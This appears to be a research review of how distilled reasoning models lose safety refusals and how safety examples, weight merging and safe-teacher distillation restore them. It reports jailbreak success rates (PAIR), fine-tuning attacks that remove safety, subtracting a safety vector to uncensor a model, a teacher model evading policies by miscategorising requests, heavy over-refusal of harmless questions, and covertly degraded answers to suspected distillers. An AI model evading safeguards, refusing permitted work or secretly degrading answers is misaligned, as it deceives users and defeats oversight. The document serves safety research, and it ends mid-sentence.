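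The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could do more harm, because an innocent suspect would get worse answers without knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with wanting an honest model. Anthropic took a more open approach when it introduced Claude Fable 5. Users can see when it intervenes over suspected distillation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic deliberately hides a separate safeguard, which makes the model less effective for some AI development work by methods such as altering the user's prompt.

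### The political response

In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorized distillation. The joint advisory that followed in September recommends altering answers, improving detection, and sharing more information between model developers, cloud companies and resellers.

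Supporters of government action argue that companies can't handle distillation attacks alone. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls industry's defenses necessary but insufficient, and points to evidence that the Chinese military has sought to use DeepSeek's models. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*.

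The word "theft" in the bill's title is contested. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that discussions of distillation often take this description for granted and argues that distillation differs from theft in important ways. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can train another. Many researchers do this every day, and when it is unauthorized, the reason is usually that it violates a company's terms of service.

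If these policies work, Chinese companies will get less data from American models, and their own models may improve more slowly, which would reduce the danger from those models' abilities. But the models wouldn't be any more likely to refuse harmful requests, because punishing a company for how it got its training data doesn't require it to add safety examples or test the student model before releasing the weights.

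## Which safety examples keep a distilled model safe, and what do they cost?

About a thousand well-made examples can restore most of the refusals that a distilled reasoning model lacks. Poor examples do little, and some have made models less safe. Even good examples usually either weaken the model's reasoning or make it refuse more harmless questions.

A developer can mix safety examples into the distillation data or use them in a separate round of training afterward. Nearly all the evidence is about the separate round, because most researchers start with a model that someone else has already distilled, such as DeepSeek's R1-Distill students. (Yong and Bach's safer version of s1.1, which had safety examples mixed into its training data, is an exception.)

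### Building a safety example

For an ordinary assistant, a safety example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. A reasoning model also needs a reasoning trace between the two, which developers usually get from another model. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the policy for its category, and R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the policy and sound logic. 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to a balanced set of 1,000. The student never sees the policy, as in the deliberative alignment that Pathmanathan and Huang tested.

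Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain with less guidance. They had the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill student answer 50,000 prompts five times each, and kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard classified all five answers as safe. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, instructed R1 to refuse whenever it identified a clear risk, then kept only clear refusals. They decided against giving R1 written policies because it sometimes bypassed them by assigning a request to a less restricted category.

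All three teams tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Unless marked otherwise, the table shows its results before and after tuning. The over-refusal figures for STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 come from later tests by Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. The SafeChain figure comes from the RealSafe-R1 team.

| | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
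|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless share | 55% | None | None |
| Source of traces | 70B R1-Distill student | R1, given a policy | R1, told to refuse clear risks |
| R1-Distill models tuned | 7B and 8B | Five, from 1.5B to 32B | Five, from 1.5B to 32B |
| Attack success, plain requests | 63.6% → 46.6% | 63.9% → 1.0% | Harm score 0.44 → 0.00 |
| Attack success, jailbreaks | 50.4% → 38.8% | 50.0% → 12.4% | Harm score 0.61 → 0.11 |
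| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 6.8% → 0.4% (8B) | 0.8% → 34.0% | 0.8% → 36.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.4% → 83.6% | 86.2% → 87.4% | 93.7% → 94.9% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 40.0% → 33.3% | 46.7% → 40.0% | 62.2% → 59.1% |

The same untuned model scored from 83.4% to 93.7% on MATH-500, so the teams clearly tested it in different ways. Changes within each column are therefore a better comparison than levels across columns. AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall of 6.7 points amounts to two problems.

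SafeChain improved refusals much less than the other two, and its selection rule may be one reason. If a model answers a request safely with probability $\alpha$, all five answers will be safe with probability

$$\alpha^5$$

as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, point out. That is 59% when $\alpha = 0.9$ but only 3% when $\alpha = 0.5$. The rule therefore keeps mostly requests that the teacher already handled reliably, and the student sees few difficult ones.

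Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help much. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, and it answered safely 67.1% of the time across four tests. The figure was 70.6% with all 40,000 SafeChain examples and 93.3% with STAR-1's 1,000.

The STAR-1 student scores almost perfectly on plain requests but is less safe against persistent attackers. Zhang, Loye and colleagues used PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting a jailbreak in response to the target's answers. PAIR succeeded on 42% of 50 requests against the STAR-1 student and 8% against the RealSafe-R1 student.

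### Safe answers with risky reasoning

A reasoning trace that ends in a refusal can still be a poor training example. Zhang, Loye and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had R1 answer them, and used a safety classifier to select the safe answers. They then trained three R1-Distill students and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 of these answers plus 100 answers to harmless questions. The average success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak attack, fell only from 76% to 63%.

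When they read R1's traces, they found five risky patterns:

- Lack of safety awareness: the reasoning never recognizes that the request is harmful.
- Strong vacillation: the reasoning recognizes the harm but weighs up giving the harmful content anyway.
- Weak vacillation: the reasoning rejects the harmful content but considers going along with the rest of the request, such as playing the character that a jailbreak asks for.
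- Harmful additions: the reasoning includes details that would help someone do harm, such as the components of a poison.
- Inconsistency: the final answer contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning.

The classifier removed many traces with the other patterns, but the share of remaining traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%. These traces contain nothing harmful, so the classifier kept them. To test whether they affected safety, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter student on sets of 250 examples. Removing traces with any of the other four patterns didn't make the student safer, but also removing those with weak vacillation cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

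This resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models. In both cases, the model searches for a way to help with a request despite having reason to refuse, and a student that learns this habit may help too much. Safety filters can also miss a risky step in a long trace because they give the whole trace a single score, as *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes.

Only 6.6% of R1's answers were free of all five patterns, so discarding the rest would have wasted nearly all the data. The researchers instead gave R1 stricter instructions to refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil them, and to begin each refusal with "Sorry". After the four models were trained on these answers, PAIR attacks succeeded against them only 13% of the time on average.

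They also tried simpler reasoning. In one version, GPT-4o wrote short traces averaging 155 tokens, compared with 397 for R1 under the stricter instruction. In another, GPT-4o followed a template that checks the request against eight categories of harm. A final version had no reasoning. The table averages the published results over the four models. Attack success covers plain requests, PAIR and another jailbreak method, and the reasoning score covers mathematics and coding.

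| Safety examples | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1, no special instruction | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, RealSafe-R1's instruction | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, stricter instruction | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, template | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Refusal without reasoning | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

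Short and template reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, so a student can learn to refuse without long deliberation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because R1 wrote the long traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones. With only 50 requests per attack, the small differences among the three best versions could be due to chance.

Leaving the reasoning out of the examples worked poorly for these models. The 7-billion-parameter student became no safer on average, and Qwen3-14B became very safe but its coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Wang, Tu and colleagues also found that R1-Distill students became safer with reasoning in the examples than without it. Ordinary assistants were safer without the reasoning. After training on STAR-1, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter assistant answered safely 93.8% of the time with it and 97.5% without it. Apparently, the examples should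 match how the student normally answers.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave a name to the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. If $J$ is a model's accuracy on reasoning tests, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its weights before and after safety training, the definition in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) amounts to

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

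Huang, Hu and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain, and separately on 1,000 from their own DirectRefusal dataset, where each response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal.

| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
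| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's reasoning accuracy. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student lost 15 points on a science test after DirectRefusal, but only one point after SafeChain. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3% with DirectRefusal and to 42.1% with SafeChain.

Jiang and colleagues had already found a similar tradeoff. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter student on GPT-3.5's answers, which contained no reasoning, instead of SafeChain's, it gave harmful answers to only 4.8% of plain requests. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Training on SafeChain's answers left the score almost unchanged, at 39.6%.

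Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable. Their results don't establish this, because they used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate that worked best for Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who saw reasoning decline markedly at higher rates. Wang, Tu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001, and training on STAR-1 lowered their five students' reasoning accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at a rate of 0.00005, and it lost 17 points. They used a different model and different tests, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who sees a large loss should try a lower learning rate before concluding that the safety data caused it.

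Over-refusal is harder to avoid. By the RealSafe-R1 team's own count, their 7-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 8.4%. One of their models declined to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Larger models did better, but even the 32-billion-parameter one refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%. The paper calls this "a slight increase", which is hard to accept. (Zhang, Loye and colleagues measured 36.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, using fewer of the questions and a different way of sampling answers.)

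Models trained on RealSafe-R1 probably over-refuse because it contains only harmful requests. SafeChain, by Jiang and colleagues, also includes harmless ones, and models trained on it hardly over-refuse. Wang, Tu and colleagues added 915 harmless requests to STAR-1, worded like its harmful ones. Across two models, the share of harmless questions answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

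Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that adding only 100 harmless examples to the training data cut over-refusal from as much as 54.7% to at most 12%, but raised attack success from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. They took the 100 questions from XSTest and measured over-refusal on the rest of XSTest, so over-refusal may be higher on questions unlike those used in training.

### When the student writes its own examples

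Safety training may reduce a student's reasoning accuracy partly because it teaches the student to write like another model. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this by having s1.1-7B rewrite existing safety examples in its own words before training on them. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples raised average reasoning accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting the STAR-1 examples raised accuracy much less, from 40.7% to 44.1%. The model had scored 57.8% before any safety training, so rewriting recovered only part of the loss.

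In ThinkSafe, a method by Lee, Park and colleagues, the student itself writes the responses it is trained on. The researchers take prompts from SafeChain and put an instruction before each harmful one, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. The student writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama-Guard filters out anything unsafe. The student answers harmless prompts without the added instruction. The researchers then delete the instruction from the harmful prompts and train the student on the results.

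Their argument for this starts with the student's probabilities before safety training, $p_0$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that its answer to some prompt passes the filter, and let $p_0^+$ be its distribution over the answers that pass. For any distribution $r$ of training answers that pass the filter,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_0) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_0^+)$$

The left side measures how far the training answers are from what the student would have written. The first term on the right is the part of this distance that is unavoidable when only safe answers are accepted. The second term is zero only if the answers follow the student's own distribution.

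Suppose a student gives an unsafe answer with probability 0.80, a refusal in its own style with probability 0.15, and a refusal in its teacher's style with probability 0.05. Training it to always refuse requires a KL divergence of at least $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ from its original distribution. Training on the student's own mixture of refusals adds nothing to this minimum, while training only on the teacher's style adds about 1.4, although both sets of answers are equally safe.

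The argument has two gaps. First, the added instruction changes the kind of refusal the student writes, so ThinkSafe's data match $p_0^+$ exactly only for harmless prompts. Lee, Park and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe's data still stay closer than a teacher's if this change is small enough. Second, as they acknowledge, a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its mathematical ability.

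The table shows their results for two models. Attack success averages their three tests of harmful requests.

| Model | Safety examples | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| R1-Distill 8B | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
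| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B much safer without reducing its reasoning accuracy. For the R1-Distill student, STAR-1 prevented more harmful answers than ThinkSafe did, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by three points and caused more over-refusal.

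The comparison probably understates what STAR-1 can do. Lee, Park and colleagues trained every model with LoRA at a low learning rate, which may have changed the models too little when the dataset had only 1,000 examples. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student still gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests after training on STAR-1, compared with 1.0% when Wang, Tu and colleagues trained all of its weights. ThinkSafe's students also had many more examples to learn from, built from SafeChain's far larger set of prompts.

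An experiment by Lee, Park and colleagues gives better evidence for the mismatch argument. They had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill student generate safety data in the same way, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell 22.6 points to about 42%. That is below the 53.8% scored by the R1-Distill student that generated the data, so Qwen did not just drop to the level of a weaker teacher.

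### Refusals that made students less safe

Like SafeChain, another safety dataset has made a model less safe. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers used LoRA to train three student models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on another multilingual set of 3,150 prompts, on which o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

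| Student | Unsafe answers (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 → 13.9 | 70.4 → 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 → 21.6 | 60.6 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 92.1 → 87.5 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up across repeated training runs, but Llama's wasn't statistically significant. Llama gave fewer safe answers than before, but the judge classed the additional failures as invalid rather than unsafe.

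The researchers propose three causes. One is "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini responds carefully to a sensitive question instead of simply refusing. A language model classified 33.1% of the training answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. The other two proposed causes are that students amplify the teacher's weaknesses and that training on a narrow task makes them forget what they had learned.

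The boundary answers probably do some harm, since all three students did better when they trained only on simple refusals. But this restriction also removed over 40% of the training data, and less training could have helped on its own. Training on a random sample of the same size would separate the two explanations.

Amplification of the teacher's weaknesses is a less convincing cause. All three students learned from the same teacher's answers, yet the increases ranged from 1.4 to 16.6 points. If the teacher's occasional lapses were responsible, some difference between the students would still have to explain why the increase was so much larger for Gemma than for Llama.

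Forgetting fits the results best. All three students lost 5 to 8 points in mathematics, which boundary answers can't easily explain, and they lost ability even when trained only on simple refusals. Llama's invalid answers also suggest general damage. The learning rate was 0.0002, 20 times the rate that Lee, Park and colleagues used with LoRA. Missing reasoning traces are unlikely to be the main problem, since Llama and Gemma are ordinary assistants, and models of that kind learned better from STAR-1 without reasoning.

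These students also had little room to become safer. Gemma and Qwen gave unsafe answers about 5% of the time before training, while R1-Distill students often do so more than half the time. Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe on plain requests, but after Lee, Park and colleagues trained it on SafeChain, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Training on another model's safety examples can thus make a model that already refuses well less safe.

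### How many examples, and whose reasoning?

A few examples may be enough to restore refusals that a student model can already write. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that ten were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse effectively, and Guo and colleagues got the same result with ten on Llama after training on harmless data had weakened its refusals. Resisting jailbreaks takes more examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and recommend about 1,000. China Unicom's team used about 50,000 on the same R1-Distill students, but the results with STAR-1 suggest that a much smaller set could have produced most of the safety improvement.

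The instruction given to the teacher matters more than which teacher writes the traces. Training the 7-billion-parameter student on R1's answers left an attack success rate of 38.0% when R1 had no special instruction and 6.7% when it had the stricter one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher, the rates were 30.0% and 14.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's short traces also left a rate of 14.7%, about twice the rate with GPT-4o's.

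The student's own reasoning traces are the best choice if the student can still refuse when told to. ThinkSafe relies on that ability, and Lee, Park and colleagues warn that the method may fail for models without earlier safety training. Their smallest R1-Distill student, which DeepSeek built from a model that had only been pretrained, still gave harmful answers to 74.1% of StrongREJECT requests after ThinkSafe training, down from 82.1%. A developer with a student like that needs a teacher's traces, preferably short ones in which the teacher refuses without hesitation, along with at least a hundred harmless examples.

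## Can safety be restored by merging weights or by learning from a safe teacher?

Merging weights and learning from a safe teacher can both restore refusals, though merging has worked poorly on distilled reasoning models. Learning from a safe teacher does less damage to the student's other skills, but the developer needs such a teacher and has to train on harmful prompts. Neither method depends on carefully written safety examples, because merging changes the weights directly and distillation trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities.

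### Averaging weights and adding a safety vector

The simplest merge is a weighted average of the student and its starting model. With $\theta$ for a model's weights and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{student}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{start}} = \theta_{\text{student}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{student}} - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

The right-hand side shows the drawback. The merge undoes the same share of everything that distillation changed, whether useful or not.

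A safety vector is more selective. The developer subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, which doesn't refuse, from those of an aligned one, which does, and adds the difference to the student:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength. The unaligned model can be made by giving a copy of the aligned one a little training on harmful answers. *LSSF* (2026) points out that this is much easier than teaching a model to refuse.

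In a hypothetical model with only two weights, one for mathematics and one for refusing, let the starting model be (1, 4) and the distilled student (5, 2). Averaging them equally gives (3, 3), which recovers half of the lost refusals but loses half of the gain in mathematics. If an unaligned copy of the starting model is (1.5, 2), subtracting it from the starting model gives a safety vector of (−0.5, 2). Adding this vector to the student gives (4.5, 4), which restores the refusals completely and loses only an eighth of the gain in mathematics. In a real model, the same weights serve many abilities, so safety and mathematics never separate this cleanly.

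Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this use of safety vectors and called it RESTA. They fine-tuned assistants on code, mathematics and instructions in three languages, then added the vector. Adding the vector cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA-style fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, and the models kept most of their new skills. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that simply averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning also reduced the loss of safety, and improved performance on the new task.

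*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) objects that RESTA changes every weight in the same way, which may harm the weights that the task depends on. *SafeMERGE* (2025) therefore merges only the layers that seem to have moved away from safe behavior. After this merge, a Llama-3.1 model trained on school mathematics scored 78.50%, higher than before, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original assistant.

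Merging can also make a model less safe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model merging and safety alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods transfer misalignment as well as expertise from the models being merged. They recommend generating safety examples and using them to guide the merge. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting a safety vector instead of adding it removes refusals and can produce an uncensored model.

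### Merging a distilled reasoning model

Averaging with the starting model can't do much to restore safety in five of the six R1-Distill students, because they started from models that had only been pretrained. The exception is the 70-billion-parameter student, which started from a finished assistant. For the other five, averaging could even reduce safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two assistants with the pretrained models they were built from. As the share of pretrained weights grew, the merged models' safety scores on a test of toxic writing fell to about the pretrained models' level.

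A developer can instead merge the student with another, safer assistant. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had given extra safety training. The table shows some of their results. The ability column averages nine tests, and lower is safer in the last two columns.

| Model | School mathematics (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average ability | HarmBench | Harm score |
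|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained assistant | 69.4 | 13.3 | 50.9 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 87.2 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Plain average | 50.4 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 0.31 | 2.08 |
| Both updates added to the base | 62.2 | 6.7 | 44.6 | 0.40 | 2.31 |
| TIES, a method that resolves conflicting changes | 0.8 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 33.3 | 59.3 | 0.08 | 1.19 |

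Simply averaging the weights produced a model that was worse at school mathematics than either original model and had a worse harm score than both. The model merged with TIES wrote nonsense, which is the only reason it scored as very safe on HarmBench. Two other standard methods failed in the same way.

The two models may have been too far apart. DeepSeek built this student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025), which Qwen had made by training an ordinary Qwen2.5 on a great deal of mathematics. The student therefore differs from the ordinary Qwen2.5 because of that training as well as the distillation. The relative size of the merged models' updates matters too. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a small Gemma model trained to refuse with another trained to classify harmful prompts. The merged model still refused but lost most of the classifier's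 skill, because the refusal update was four to five times larger. With a reasoning student, the larger update could easily be the one for reasoning.

ReasonAny does better by choosing which weights to take from each model. Yang and colleagues found that the student's reasoning depended mostly on weights with small gradients. When they added only the 10% of the student's changes with the lowest gradients to the base model, it solved 83.2% of the school mathematics problems. Adding the changes with the highest gradients ruined the model. ReasonAny takes the student's changes where gradients are low and the safe model's where they are high, and drops any weight selected from both.

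The merged model was as safe as the safety-trained assistant on HarmBench, but the paper's claim that it retained "robust reasoning performance" holds only for easier problems. It solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with the student's 18. On MATH-500 it scored 69.4%, below even the assistant's 74.0%. The results also don't include a test of over-refusal, which merging with a cautious assistant could well increase.

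Merging can preserve more reasoning ability than this. The method in *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines an assistant with a reasoning model and leaves the reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics almost unchanged, although it was designed to improve instruction following, not safety. *SafeGene* (2026) restores safety partly through distillation. It distills an aligned teacher's safety into a small adapter on a damaged model, then adds the adapter's most useful layers to other fine-tuned models, using a few examples to set how strongly those layers are applied.

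### One teacher for harmful prompts and another for the task

Capability-focused distillation leaves harmful requests out of the loss. Developers can put them back and let a safe model supply the targets. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, do this with a method called ROPD, which repairs a damaged model using two fixed teachers. On harmful prompts, the teacher is the original aligned model. On task prompts, it is the damaged model itself, so that the student keeps its skill:

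$$q_t = \begin{cases} q_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ q_{\text{damaged}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if it comes from the task} \end{cases}$$

The loss at each token compares $q_t$ with the student's probabilities $p_t$:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{a \in K_t} q_t(a)\log\frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + \bar q_t \log\frac{\bar q_t}{\bar p_t}$$

$K_t$ contains the teacher's likeliest tokens, 50 of them in one set of experiments, and $\bar q_t$ and $\bar p_t$ are the total probabilities that teacher and student give to all the others. The student begins as a copy of the damaged model, so its loss on task prompts starts at zero, and at first only the harmful prompts change it. (Despite the name, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes anything. It goes through stored examples token by token.)

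The damage came from an attack, which is harsher than ordinary distillation. Guo, Ma and colleagues trained three assistants on data that mixed examples of a useful skill, such as writing SQL queries, with 1,500 harmful examples. The attacker could use plain text, the model's own chat template or a custom template, and the defender didn't know which. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL accuracy first, then attack success rate. The researchers tested each model in the format used for its repair. Rollback, which moves some of the weights back toward the original, is a partial merge.

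| Repair | Chat attack, chat repair (%) | Chat attack, plain repair (%) | Custom attack, chat repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never attacked | 0.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 18.6 | 0.0 / 1.7 |
| ROPD | 62.6 / 2.4 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 61.2 / 2.3 |
| RESTA | 60.0 / 6.3 | 3.6 / 53.1 | 57.5 / 47.6 |
| Rollback | 58.8 / 30.9 | 41.1 / 28.9 | 57.2 / 84.0 |

Before repair, the attacked models had SQL accuracies of about 61% and attack success rates of 62% to 65%. ROPD reduced harmful answers to nearly the original model's level whenever the defender repaired the model in its chat template. RESTA depended much more on the format. It did about as well as ROPD on Gemma in chat format, but when the attacker had used plain text, it cut Qwen's SQL accuracy from 68.3% to 12.3%.

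Guo, Ma and colleagues also repaired Llama in chat format and then tested it in plain text. ROPD seems to have restored the original's safety almost exactly, including its weakness in plain text, where the attack success rate was 19.7% after repair and 18.6% for the original. The researchers instead take the rise from 2.4% in chat format to 19.7% in plain text as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. The repair did fail when the formats were reversed. After repair in plain text, the attack success rate in chat format stayed at 26.0% even with all 6,500 examples, compared with 1.7% for the original.

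In the matching format, 250 harmful and 1,250 task examples were enough to repair the models, and training took about 15 minutes. Doubling the data raised the rate of harmful answers to 9.3%, and doubling it again lowered the rate to 1.8%, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance. The experiments measured only harmful answers and skill at the task, so they would not show whether the repaired models refused more harmless questions.

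For DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, the two teachers would be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student itself. But Llama-3.3 doesn't normally write long reasoning before it answers, so its probabilities might be a poor guide within a reasoning trace.

### A teacher that refuses everything

A developer without a safer model can make a teacher out of the student. In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the same model with the refusal direction added to its activations at every token. This teacher refused 97% to 100% of 805 harmless requests. Asked who Larry Page is, the Llama version replied that it couldn't help with hacking or fraud. Yet the students refused only 1.2% to 4.0% of the same requests, close to the original models' 1.4% to 2.2%.

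The student never sees the teacher refuse a harmless request. It writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, where refusing is the right response, and the teacher corrects only those. The loss also covers just 50 tokens, the set $S$, instead of the whole vocabulary:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{a \in S} p_t(a) \log \frac{p_t(a)}{q_t(a)}$$

To choose the 50 tokens, Li, An and colleagues had the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions and compared its probabilities for the first few tokens with the original model's. They kept the tokens that most often became much more likely, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". But when they used the original model's own answers instead, the set filled up with line breaks, and Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

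Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary also softens what the loss asks for. Setting the derivative of one term to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p_t(a)}{q_t(a)} + 1 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p_t(a) = \frac{q_t(a)}{e} \approx 0.37\,q_t(a)$$

If the teacher assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student assigns it 0.33. Li, An and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one, which removes this gap. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate then fell to 0.21% instead of 1.48%, but its average ability score was three points lower.

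Training only on harmful prompts can't fully explain why the students don't over-refuse, because STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 also contain only harmful requests and caused a good deal of over-refusal. SafeSteer's training is much lighter, with only 25 updates, and its students could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The test was also fairly easy and may have missed some over-refusal, because ordinary requests contain few of the alarming words that lead models to refuse harmless requests in XSTest.

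SafeSteer is better evidence about strengthening refusals than about repairing them, because the four assistants had average attack success rates of only 2.9% to 5.3% before training. The rate fell by about two thirds for both Qwen models, but only from 5.26% to 4.06% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. Average ability stayed within a point when the models always chose their most likely token, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 4.5 points with ordinary random sampling.

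### Matching whole answers can teach over-refusal

On-policy distillation usually compares the student with the teacher one token at a time, but it can also compare the probabilities they assign to entire answers. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that comparing entire answers can make the student refuse far more harmless prompts than the teacher does. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless prompts, while the student trained by comparing entire answers refused nearly all of them. With token-by-token training, the student's refusal rates on both kinds of prompt moved toward the teacher's.

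The reason is that a student can reduce its disagreement with the teacher by choosing answers on which there is little to disagree about. Refusals are short and formulaic, while helpful answers are long and varied. Strauss and colleagues prove that matching whole answers has the same effect on each token as matching an altered teacher:

$$\tilde q(a \mid c) \propto q(a \mid c)\; e^{-D(c,\,a)}$$

where $D(c,a)$ is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after token $a$. Suppose the teacher would begin its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%. If the divergence over the rest of the answer is 10 after "Sure" and 1 after "Sorry", the altered teacher says "Sorry" 99.9% of the time.

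The direction of the KL divergence matters as well. At a single position, the push that training gives to token $a$ is proportional to

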